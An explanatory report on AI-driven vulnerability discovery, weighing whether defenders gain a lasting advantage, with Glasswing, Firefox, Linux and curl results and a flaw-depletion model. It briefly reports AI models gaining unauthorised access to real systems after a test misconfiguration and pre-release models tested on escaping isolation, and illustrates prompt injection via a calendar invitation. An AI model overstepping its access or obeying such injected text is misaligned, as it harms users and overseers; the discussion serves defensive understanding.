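# Whether AI can strengthen cybersecurity and protect the AI agents built later

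## What the argument claims and the terms it needs

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and data from unauthorised access. Much of it concerns mistakes in software. Large programs run to millions of lines, and some of the errors in them let an attacker read private files, crash a machine or take it over. For a long time only a few specialists could find the subtle errors, but by 2026 general-purpose AI models could find them too. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the AI company Anthropic would lend an unreleased model to selected organisations for defensive work. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious errors, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

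Attackers and defenders can point the same kind of model at the same code, so it is not obvious who comes out ahead. Several developers and governments are hopeful that defenders will, and some go further, claiming that work done with today's models will keep protecting people, and the AI systems they rely on, once models are far more capable. Anthropic called Project Glasswing a step toward "giving defenders a durable advantage". The UK AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a notice of joint work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes foundations that organisations can build now to help "retain a defender advantage as AI capabilities improve". Nearly everyone agrees that AI helps defenders somewhat, but people disagree about whether the help will last and whether it will extend to later AI systems.

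### The life of one flaw

An invented example introduces most of the terms. Suppose that in 2011 a volunteer writes a free software library, which is reusable code, for reading calendar files. One routine copies an event's title into a space in memory that holds 200 characters, without checking that the title fits. This causes no harm for years, because the only program that uses the library stops its users from typing more than 100 characters. Then in 2016 another programmer adapts the library to read invitations that arrive by email. Now anyone can send a title of any length, and whatever does not fit overwrites memory that the program needs for something else.

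At that moment the old mistake becomes a *vulnerability*, or flaw, which is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the designers meant to prevent. The five-year delay is realistic. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in a widely used video library. The error dates from 2003, became a vulnerability when programmers reorganised the code in 2010, and went unnoticed until Anthropic's model found it in 2026.

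From 2016 the calendar flaw is also a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that has no repair because the software's maintainers do not yet know of it. Other people may know of it, and a criminal or an intelligence agency that found it in 2019 would have good reason to keep it secret. To benefit from it, they would need an *exploit*, a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to achieve an effect. Writing an exploit is a separate task from finding the flaw, and often a harder one. Any long enough title might crash the mail program, but an expert could need weeks to construct a title that gives an attacker control of the machine, and for some flaws nobody ever succeeds.

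In March 2026 a security company sets an AI agent to work on the library. An *agent* is an AI model that acts over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a command line. This one reads the code, flags the missing check as a possible flaw, crashes the library by giving it a very long title, and writes a report. The report then needs *triage*, which means checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and how soon it must be repaired. The company does some of this before sending the report, but the maintainer has to do it again. The maintainer is still the volunteer from 2011, who has a day job and perhaps forty other reports waiting.

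The company sends its report privately and agrees to say nothing in public until the maintainer has had time to act. This is called *coordinated disclosure*, and the maintainer customarily gets 90 days. Carlini and colleagues give Anthropic's limit as 90 days plus another 45.

In May the volunteer publishes a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. It adds one line that checks the length of the title. The danger rises for people who have not yet installed it, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what the added line is for. Security researchers call a flaw that is known but still open on many machines an "N-day". A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. Phones install this one within a week. An accounting program carries its own copy of the library, which its makers do not notice until September. A hospital's appointment system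 carries another copy, and the firm that built the system closed in 2022. The flaw is gone only when the hospital unplugs that system in 2033, 22 years after the mistake and seven years after an agent found the vulnerability in an afternoon.

A lot of software is like the hospital's. The Record reported in May 2026 that the NCSC had warned of many hidden flaws left by decades of insecure and outdated code. The NCSC said that AI could expose these flaws much faster than before, and that organisations may face more updates than they have ever had to handle. It added that some old systems may no longer be worth keeping if nobody can secure them.

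### Five premises

Public statements of the argument are short and leave most of the steps out. Written in full, it needs five premises:

1. Current AI finds real flaws at scale.
2. The repairs reach real machines.
3. The gain lasts as models improve.
4. The systems that people harden now are the ones that later agents will depend on.
5. Attackers do not gain more from the same progress.

However many reports AI produces, the claim about finding flaws is true in a useful sense only if the flaws matter and few of the reports are false alarms, because checking a doubtful report takes time that a real one needs. The maintainers who triage reports also write most of the repairs. OpenAI cites an estimate that open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, underpins 70–90% of modern software, and notes that small teams with little time or money maintain many of its critical projects.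 So the claim that repairs arrive depends partly on people who don't work for AI companies, and then on everyone who has to install the updates.

The gain may not last. Even if people repair every flaw that the models of 2026 can find, a better model in 2028 may find more, and attackers will have that model or one like it. The gain will last only if the flaws begin to run out or new code has far fewer of them. Greg Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*, an essay about how OpenAI defends itself, puts his hope mainly in new code. OpenAI has started to train models to write secure programs, and Brockman expects the models' mathematical ability to make *formal verification* (a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program has a precisely stated property) practical. Carlini and colleagues point instead to the history of fuzzers, tools that feed a program masses of random input to see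 whether it crashes. When programmers first used fuzzers at large scale, people worried that attackers would use them to find more flaws. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence.

The argument links today's security work to later agents through the software they share. An agent in 2028 will probably run on the operating systems, browsers and libraries that people are repairing today, just as the calendar library is used in a mail program, an accounting package and a hospital. Some security work is more directly aimed at AI systems. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic has pre-release models try to break out of the software that isolates them, so that its engineers can find and patch the weak points. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the company's chief executive,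 Dario Amodei, on delaying the training of the next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve that model's alignment and the security around it. Still, much of what a later agent depends on will be software that nobody has written yet, or internal systems that no outside project ever examines.

The premise about attackers is a comparison between attackers and defenders, and it could be false even if the other four premises are true. Researchers use the term *offence-defence balance* for how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with what defenders must spend to stop them. If AI halves defenders' costs but cuts attackers' costs to a tenth, defenders are worse off even though their tools have improved.

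This argument is easily confused with a weaker one, which says that defenders should use AI because attackers will use it regardless. The weaker argument requires only that AI finds some flaws and that some of those flaws get repaired, so it would hold even if attackers were winning. Much of what officials have said supports only this weaker version. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) told business leaders that adversaries already use AI and that defenders must do the same. The agencies expect AI to improve defence over time but to make threats faster and more sophisticated in the meantime. In an April 2026 speech covered by ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously*, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said AI could be a net positive for defence, depending on how people adopt,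 secure and shape it. Developers tend to go further. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI systems, if pointed in the right direction, to be among the best tools for defending against other AI that is built carelessly or used maliciously.

### Three meanings of "protecting later agents"

The conclusion is ambiguous even if we grant all five premises. Suppose that in 2028 a company has an agent manage its director's calendar, and the agent reads invitations through the library from the example, which was patched long before.

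Protecting the agent can mean protecting the software it runs on. The patch does this by preventing an over-long title from corrupting the machine's memory, so an outsider cannot use that flaw to take over the agent's computer.

It can also mean protecting the agent's behaviour from manipulation by outsiders. For example, an invitation might have a short, well-formed title that asks whoever reads it to send the director's appointments to an outside address. The library checks the length, finds nothing wrong and passes the title on, as it was designed to do. If the agent then does what the title asks, a *prompt injection* has succeeded. A prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads, such as a web page or email, so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The weakness here lies in how the model treats the text it reads and in how much the company lets the agent do without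 asking, not in the library.

An attacker can also steal the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run the model without the developer's safeguards. A thief who is an employee, or has an employee's password, may not need a software flaw. In its published safety roadmap, Anthropic treats security as only as strong as its weakest point and plans many separate improvements to the internal systems that hold its weights. ITPro reports that one step is to let fewer people and automated accounts access the weights. Theft also harms different people, because the director's agent goes on working as before and the danger comes from the copy, which runs on a machine where the developer can't watch it or switch it off.

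Sound software helps with the other two problems, since an attacker who controls a server can steal weights from it or alter what an agent reads, but it is not enough to solve either. Likewise, a model that ignored every hostile instruction would still be vulnerable to someone who had taken over the computer it runs on, and its weights would be as easy to copy as any other model's. For an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes the weights, theft is not a concern, but software flaws and prompt injection remain.

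All of this concerns outsiders. What an agent does of its own accord is a separate but current subject. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in setting up a test left the models connected to the internet.

### The case against

The opposing argument is that a model that gets better at repairing flaws also gets better at attacking, because both tasks require understanding what is wrong and how an outsider could reach it. On this view, the same improvement helps attackers more than defenders, since an attacker needs only one open flaw while a defender must close every flaw on every machine.

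Developers accept that attack and defence share knowledge. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) concedes that defensive and offensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques". Carlini and colleagues go further and attribute their model's skill at both patching and exploiting flaws to the same general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, none of which Anthropic had aimed at hacking. A published patch can also show attackers how to exploit the flaw it fixes. Laurente-Ticong's *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (2026) reports that Google discovered an AI system designed to analyse published patches and generate exploits from them. According to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, ordinary practice assumes that people have time to patch after a flaw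 becomes known. Such tools undermine that assumption if they work quickly.

Attacks take effort as well as knowledge, and many systems have been safe mainly because no skilled attacker bothered with them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents which adapt to unfamiliar systems with little human help make these neglected targets, such as the hospital's appointment system, worth attacking. The paper cites work suggesting that agents will benefit attackers more than defenders, and it proposes that defenders build hacking agents of their own. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also starts from the unequal tasks of attackers and defenders, and predicts that attackers will gain in the near term and defenders possibly later.

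Defenders have advantages that the short version of the argument leaves out. They can search their own code for flaws before they release it, when no attacker has seen it. A single flaw is also often not enough to do serious damage, because a well-designed system makes an intruder get through several independent barriers, as Brockman says OpenAI's own systems do. And a developer can give defenders a strong model before anyone else has it. The value of that head start depends on how long it lasts, and Brockman says open-weight models with hacking ability are only a few months behind the best restricted ones. Coordinated disclosure customarily allows 90 days, or about three months, just to produce a patch, and installing it on every machine takes longer.

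## Finding software flaws with current AI models

The argument's first premise, that current AI finds real flaws at scale, was hard to defend two years ago. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes early trials in which the browser maker had models such as GPT-4 read high-risk code. The trials showed some promise, but too many of the reported flaws were false alarms for Mozilla to use the method widely. Open-source maintainers had similar trouble with reports from strangers. Anyone could produce a plausible report with one prompt, and the maintainer needed far longer to show that it was wrong.

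AI models had some isolated successes. In November 2024 Google announced that its agent Big Sleep had found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty code reached an official release. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes finding a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with OpenAI's o3 model and no agent tools. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AI Cyber Challenge, a $29.5 million contest for systems that find and patch flaws on their own. Team Atlanta won with a system that did both in complex open-source projects, and several members later joined Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), they had learned how much engineering a language model needs around it before it can review code as a professional would.

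### How an AI review proceeds

Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of websites and applications, got poor results when it first tried pointing a coding agent at a program and asking for vulnerabilities. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) estimates that one session on a program of 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the places an attacker might try. After that, the agent reaches the limit on how much text it can hold and may lose its earlier findings. Models also tend to report flaws whether or not the code has any, hedged with phrases such as "could in theory".

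Cloudflare therefore splits the work among many agents. One group reads the whole program and writes a description of how it is built, where outside data enters and which parts trust which others. The group then uses this description to draw up a list of narrow tasks, each of which is to look for one kind of flaw in one part of the code. About fifty agents work through the list at the same time. An agent that suspects a flaw writes a small test program and runs it. If the test doesn't trigger the flaw, the agent revises its guess and tries again.

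Another agent, which has different instructions and cannot report flaws of its own, rereads the code and tries to disprove each finding. Cloudflare found that this check removes many more false findings than telling the first agent to be careful. The system then merges reports that share a cause. For flaws in shared libraries, further agents trace whether an outsider's data can reach the flaw, which Cloudflare considers the most important stage. In a 2015 review of the calendar library from the earlier example, the first agents would probably have noticed the missing length check, but tracing would have shown that no outsider could reach it yet. By 2017 the library had begun to read emailed invitations, so tracing would have shown that an outsider could reach it.

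The remaining flaws need to be ranked, since nobody can repair them all at once. In Anthropic's open-source work, the model estimates how severe each flaw is, and people then reassess the rating.

Microsoft's system, codenamed MDASH, uses more than 100 specialised agents and several models. Some agents argue for and against each finding, and the system gives more weight to a suspected flaw if a second model fails to refute it. Microsoft tested it on a program containing 21 deliberate flaws, taken from its job interviews for security researchers. MDASH found all 21 and raised no false alarms. Microsoft had never published the code, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training, but a result on one small test program is weak evidence of the false-alarm rate on something the size of Windows.

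Microsoft also reports results on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 known flaws. The system gets a description of each flaw and must produce an input that triggers it, so the benchmark mostly measures how well a system confirms flaws. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* reports that a later version of MDASH scored 96.5%, counting any crash as a success, even if a different flaw caused it. MDASH missed 52 cases. In 34 of them it identified the flaw but could not build an input that proved it, and in only eight it failed to identify the flaw.

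### How this differs from fuzzing

Fuzzing, the older method of trying masses of random input, involves no understanding of the code. The crashes it finds are good evidence because anyone can reproduce them, but people have to do a fair amount of work first. To fuzz the calendar library, someone would write a small program that passes inputs to it, get the two to build together and collect valid calendar files for the fuzzer to alter. The library would reject nearly every input not based on those files before reaching the routine that copies titles, but a fuzzer that had them would probably expose the missing length check quickly.

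Fuzzers do worse on flaws that appear only after a particular series of events. Firefox processes web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits the damage if an attacker takes it over. Mozilla says that flaws that let an attacker escape the sandbox are notoriously difficult to find by fuzzing, and that AI covers them much more thoroughly. The models also found Firefox flaws that were 15 and 20 years old. Fuzzers had missed another flaw for years, even though triggering it took only a table with more rows than a counter in the program could hold. The oldest flaw that Anthropic reported in April 2026 was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

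AI review takes labour to set up too. Mozilla's engineers built their system on top of their fuzzing equipment and spent much time adapting it to Firefox. AI review and fuzzing also work well together. Microsoft's MDASH sometimes uses fuzzing to prove a flaw. It fails most often at proving flaws, so Microsoft plans to borrow build instructions and sample inputs from OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software.

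### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic published the first results of Project Glasswing on 22 May 2026. In about a month, the company and roughly 50 partner organisations had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software, and several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Outsiders cannot check most of these results because the partners mostly examined private code.

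The open-source results are easier to assess. Anthropic ran the model on more than 1,000 projects, and it reported 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. By late May, people had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical. Six independent security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did a little. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. The model had rated the other 493 real flaws too severely.

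Anthropic estimates the total by applying the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 reports in the group, which gives about 3,870. The company therefore expects "nearly 3,900" serious flaws from the scan, even if the model finds nothing more. This assumes that the unchecked reports are like the checked ones. If the reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the true number is lower. The rates also don't cover the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low. Still, about nine in ten of the checked reports described a real mistake, making them far more accurate than the reports that had been wasting maintainers' time. Few of the flaws had patches yet, and the accuracy of the findings was later disputed.

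Cloudflare, one of the partners, ran the model on more than fifty of its code repositories. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and that its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare adds that false alarms were consistently more common in languages such as C and C++, where programmers manage memory themselves, than in languages that rule out many memory errors automatically.

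Mozilla has published more detail than any other partner. Claude found 22 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148 in February 2026, 14 of them high severity, according to SC Media. Mythos Preview then found 271 flaws that were fixed in Firefox 150, released in April. Mozilla's later breakdown lists 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Before that breakdown, SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* inferred that many were probably minor, because only three flaws in the official list of repairs named Claude. The list did not show how many were serious because Mozilla groups the flaws it finds itself under a few shared entries. The three that named Claude came from an earlier batch and were not among the 271.

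Mozilla usually rates a flaw by the way the program crashes, without trying to write an exploit, so a high rating does not mean that anyone could have used the flaw to take over a browser. An attacker generally needs to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection. Those layers held up fairly well. Mozilla had earlier changed the browser's design to close off a route out of the sandbox, and its logs show that the model tried that route many times and failed.

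Improvement in the model also explains only part of the rise from 22 flaws to 271. Mozilla credits both better models and its own better methods of directing them, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Still, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. By its rough breakdown, AI review found about 345 of the 423, outsiders reported 41, and older techniques such as fuzzing found most of the rest.

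### Results from other developers

Other companies' models now find comparable numbers of flaws. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described one run of an automated system that searched the Linux kernel for flaws letting someone with limited access to a machine gain full control of it. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, outlines stages much like Cloudflare's: some agents choose which code to examine, others read it, and a third group tests the suspected flaws on isolated virtual machines. OpenAI added a fourth group that wrote exploits.

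Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the system began with 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724. It then wrote 1,169 working exploits, which covered 948 distinct flaws after OpenAI accounted for variants. Working exploits are more convincing evidence than a model's severity ratings because they show that a flaw is real and that it matters. The tests used a standard version of Linux with its protections switched on. People reviewed the findings before OpenAI reported them, according to an Axios story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

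Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports a cost of roughly $1,280 per flaw. In July, an earlier OpenAI model had found and exploited 166 such flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The cost per flaw therefore fell by more than half in three months, even though Linux developers were repairing the kernel throughout. Slashdot reports that the newer model also found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, months after Mozilla's large round of repairs.

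Companies outside the United States also have such models. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped people find more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. According to figures the article cites from the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, each new kernel release fixed roughly 500 catalogued flaws for several years, and the number is now close to 2,000.

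Microsoft engineers used MDASH to find 16 Windows flaws announced in May 2026 and at least ten more in a later monthly update. In *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, Krebs (2026) counts 1,093 fixes by the company in November and more than 1,400 in October, up from an average of about 100 a month a year earlier. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many, but has not said how many came from MDASH, other tools or people outside the company. Google fixed 213 flaws in a single Chrome release in November, but Krebs does not say whether AI was involved.

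Microsoft can read the source code of Windows, which gives it a clear advantage over outsiders. *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026) notes that attackers were already using only one of the flaws fixed in Microsoft's November update. Childs thinks this makes sense because AI is better at working out what a patch repairs than at finding and exploiting flaws in software whose source code is private. Owners of private code may therefore get more out of AI review than their attackers do. Linux and Firefox lack this protection because anyone can read their code.

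Most of the flaws in these counts would never have hurt anyone. Krebs quotes Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti, who says that people have catalogued about 95,000 vulnerabilities across all software makers in 2026. Over the same period, the US government's cybersecurity agency added 217 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The list surely misses some, and nobody can tell in advance which flaws an attacker will pick. But repairing ten times as many flaws does not necessarily reduce attacks tenfold.

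### How much the newest models added

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence for the two claims separately. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploiting flaws was real.

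The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear, partly because the best models had already nearly mastered every suitable benchmark. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations publicly recorded. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after the model became available to them. But Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in free use of the model, and organisations that suddenly search much harder will find more flaws even with the models they already had.

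Some results suggest that older models would have done nearly as well. Curl, a program for transferring data, is among the most carefully checked code in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools on it before Mythos Preview. The new model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at this than the earlier tools. The start-up AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw that someone else has already located is easier than finding it in a large program. Cloudflare ran other leading models through its own system, and they found a fair number of the same bugs but could not combine several minor bugs into one serious attack. They would describe an interesting bug well but not determine whether anyone could exploit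 it.

Epoch AI thinks newer models improve discovery in practice mostly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The ability to write exploits helps with this, because a model can test whether a suspected flaw is real before a person has to. That may matter a great deal to a maintainer with forty reports waiting, even if an older model would have found much the same real flaws.

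The security expert Bruce Schneier was blunter, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He complained that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically, found something "fishy" in the figures, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details.

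Anthropic withheld them, as is usual in coordinated disclosure, because a full description of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers use it. The company promised much more detail once patches were widely installed. In the meantime it named a few repaired flaws, including one in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that could have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The reason for withholding the rest is a good one, but it leaves outsiders unable to check most of the totals. Schneier's flat denial is also hard to verify, since a proper comparison would need the same data.

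The two sides disagree less than they seem to on the main point. Anthropic accepts that many publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws. It claims an advantage for Mythos Preview only in finding the most sophisticated flaws and in exploiting the flaws it finds. The first premise therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic's unpublished data or on Mythos Preview outperforming other models.

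## Whether the supply of flaws can run out

Fixing flaws protects people for long only if the next model doesn't find just as many in the same code. Nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, so counting can't show whether they will run out. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor (2026), who works for Anthropic, calls this one of the most important and hardest questions a security engineer has to answer. Gaynor adds that people tend to assume flaws will keep turning up at the same rate, and that this assumption repeatedly fails when new tools arrive.

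### Sparse and dense search

An attacker can use a flaw only until defenders find and repair it. When both sides depended on scarce experts, each could examine only a small part of the world's software, so they rarely found the same flaws and attackers could keep using most of what they found. If defenders find most of the flaws that exist, attackers can keep using only a much smaller share.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker finds 50 of them. If defenders independently find and repair 5% of all the flaws, they will on average remove 2.5 of the attacker's 50, leaving 47.5. If they find and repair 80%, the attacker will on average have 10 left.

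The 5% is roughly what researchers measured before AI was used to search for flaws. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-days and their exploits. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used records of more than 4,300 publicly reported flaws and put the yearly figure at 15–20%. The estimates may differ because secret collections contain flaws that are harder to find. On either estimate, an attacker could expect at least four-fifths of its stock to remain undiscovered by others for a year.

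The example holds the attacker at 50 flaws, but AI helps attackers find more flaws too. If each side independently finds 80% of the 1,000 flaws, the attacker finds 800, defenders repair 640 of those, and 160 remain usable. That is more than three times the 47.5 that remain when each side finds 5%. If the two sides search equally hard and independently, improving on that 5% leaves the attacker with more usable flaws until each side finds 95%. The number peaks at 250, when each side finds half. Defenders do better if they search first, or if the two sides find the same flaws more often than chance would predict.

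Defenders and attackers are more likely to find the same flaws if they use the same model. Suppose defenders find and fix only 80 of 1,000 flaws, but those 80 include 40 of the 50 the attacker found. The attacker has 10 left, the same number as would remain on average if defenders had fixed a random 80% of all the flaws, even though 920 are still in the code.

Linux developers already see many duplicate bug reports. Slashdot quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complaining about "enormous duplication" because many people run the same tools and so report the same bugs. The kernel's security team warns in new documentation that several researchers regularly report the same AI-discovered bug, often on the same day. Torvalds concluded, in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware, that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". The software engineer Filippo Valsorda argues that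 many flaws are "shallow" to language models, so a maintainer can ban someone who sends careless reports and wait for another person to describe the same flaw better.

Different tools overlap less in the flaws they find. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared Fuzzilli, a specialised fuzzer, with Big Sleep, an AI agent. Google runs both on V8, the part of Chrome that executes web pages' JavaScript. Google's bug records for April to September 2026 showed a 25% overlap in the flaws the two reported. These records tend to miss duplicates, so Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, also ran experiments on flaws reported since 2023, which put the overlap at roughly 60%. An attacker whose tools differ from the defenders' could therefore keep a good part of its stock of flaws. An attacker with a better model in 2028 can also look for the 910 flaws that neither side found in 2026.

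### How quickly discoveries slow down

How much a later search finds depends on how quickly searching gets harder. Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had modelled this before the current generation of models existed. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, use a power law:

R = C t^(−α)

Here R is the number of new flaws found per week and t is the number of weeks since the search began. C is roughly the initial rate, and α (alpha) describes how much harder each flaw is to find than the one before. A searcher with a high α finds the easy flaws and then little else. A low α describes a creative searcher, who keeps finding new kinds of flaw after the easy ones are gone. Adding up the discoveries from week T₁ to week T₂ gives the total, S:

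S = C / (1 − α) × [T₂^(1−α) − T₁^(1−α)]

Lohn and Jackson took their values from earlier experiments. In one, researchers ran a simple fuzzer on the video software FFmpeg for 18 days and found 400 distinct crashes. Many crashes share a cause, so these probably represent about 36 separate bugs. That gives C = 85.5 if α is 3, the middle of the range measured for such fuzzers. The human figures come from a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. For all participants together, C was about 6 and α about 0.4. Lohn and Jackson also considered a hypothetical AI that starts at the human rate but has one-tenth the α.

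| Searcher | C | α | Flaws found, weeks 1–52 | Flaws found, weeks 1–520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fuzzer | 85.5 | 3 | 43 | 43 |
| Human crowd | 6 | 0.4 | 97 | 416 |
| Imagined creative AI | 6 | 0.04 | about 270 | about 2,500 |

The fuzzer finds flaws much faster at first but is practically finished within months. With α = 3, the exponent 1 − α is −2, so the term containing T₂ shrinks towards zero and the total can never pass 43. For the human crowd the exponent is 0.6, so T₂^0.6 grows for as long as the search continues. The crowd's rate falls from six flaws a week at the start to about 1.2 after a year and one every two weeks after ten years, which is too slow a decline for the total to level off. The same is true for any α below 1. A real program has a finite number of flaws, as Lohn and Jackson acknowledge, so the formula must fail eventually, but they saw no sign that human searchers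 were near that point.

This led Lohn and Jackson to fear creative search tools more than fast ones. A developer can run a fast, uncreative tool before release and find nearly every flaw it will ever find, which leaves little for an attacker with the same tool. With a creative tool, the developer eventually has to stop searching and release the program, and an attacker who keeps searching will find more flaws. Each one is another flaw for defenders to repair and attackers to exploit. Lohn and Jackson thought that developing such tools could be counterproductive, by "continually flooding the market with vulnerabilities".

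The values for AI are assumptions, and the human value of α may partly reflect flaws added after the search began, because companies usually keep changing the products that their bounty programmes cover. An older dispute involved the same difficulty. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (Rescorla, 2005) found no clear evidence in public records that finding and fixing flaws was using up the supply. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) then separated old code from new in the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62% had been there since the start of the study. Reports of these old flaws became rarer, but slowly, and half of the flaws lasted at least 2.6 years.

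### What later searches of the same code found

One person who co-wrote Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview is much more hopeful, and estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, probably found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model can find as many old flaws there, because too few are left.

The figure is a guess, as its author says, but there are reasons for it. Nobody had ever searched most of this code for flaws, so the model had plenty of easy ones to find. Severe flaws also tend to be fairly easy to spot for anyone who is looking for them and reads the right lines, and a model can read every line. The author makes exceptions for flaws that depend on the exact timing of two operations, some memory-reuse errors, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols.

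Mozilla's experience offers some support. In a post quoted in LWN's *Firefox*, its engineers wrote that they had found no category or complexity of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. This would suggest that the model has few blind spots compared with human experts. But Mozilla could compare only flaws that somebody had found, so the comparison wouldn't reveal a kind of flaw that both people and the model miss.

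A better test is to search the same code again, and the most detailed public record is for curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program. In May, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found one low-severity flaw. The scan covered 176,000 lines of code, according to AISLE, so a single find might suggest that curl had almost no flaws left.

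Curl had many more flaws. AISLE (2026) describes a wave of research after Stenberg's announcement, which led to a curl release with 18 catalogued vulnerabilities, a record at the time. AISLE's own finds included the oldest security flaw yet reported in curl, so it was almost certainly in the code that Mythos Preview had scanned. In his weekly update of 9 October 2026, Stenberg counted 24 vulnerabilities awaiting the next release, another record. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits AISLE's engineers and their AI tools with 35 published curl vulnerabilities over about a year.

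Most of these flaws were minor, though one of the 24 was rated high severity. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl another 45 reports. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says that the developers accepted only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains the low acceptance rate. Anthropic doesn't appear to say which model the service uses, so the result can't show how a particular newer model compares with Mythos Preview. Still, if serious flaws were becoming scarce in a small, closely examined program, one would expect a long list of mostly trivial findings.

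Larger and less examined programs can still have many flaws left after a search. Radare2, a tool for analysing software, has over a million lines of code and one main maintainer, who works on it as a hobby and writes under the name pancake. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that pancake had already fixed everything found in an earlier search with OpenAI's tools. The same Anthropic service then sent 372 reports, and pancake found no false alarms among them. Looking for similar mistakes nearby expanded the list to roughly 1,500 findings, although some were duplicates and others called for a broader redesign.

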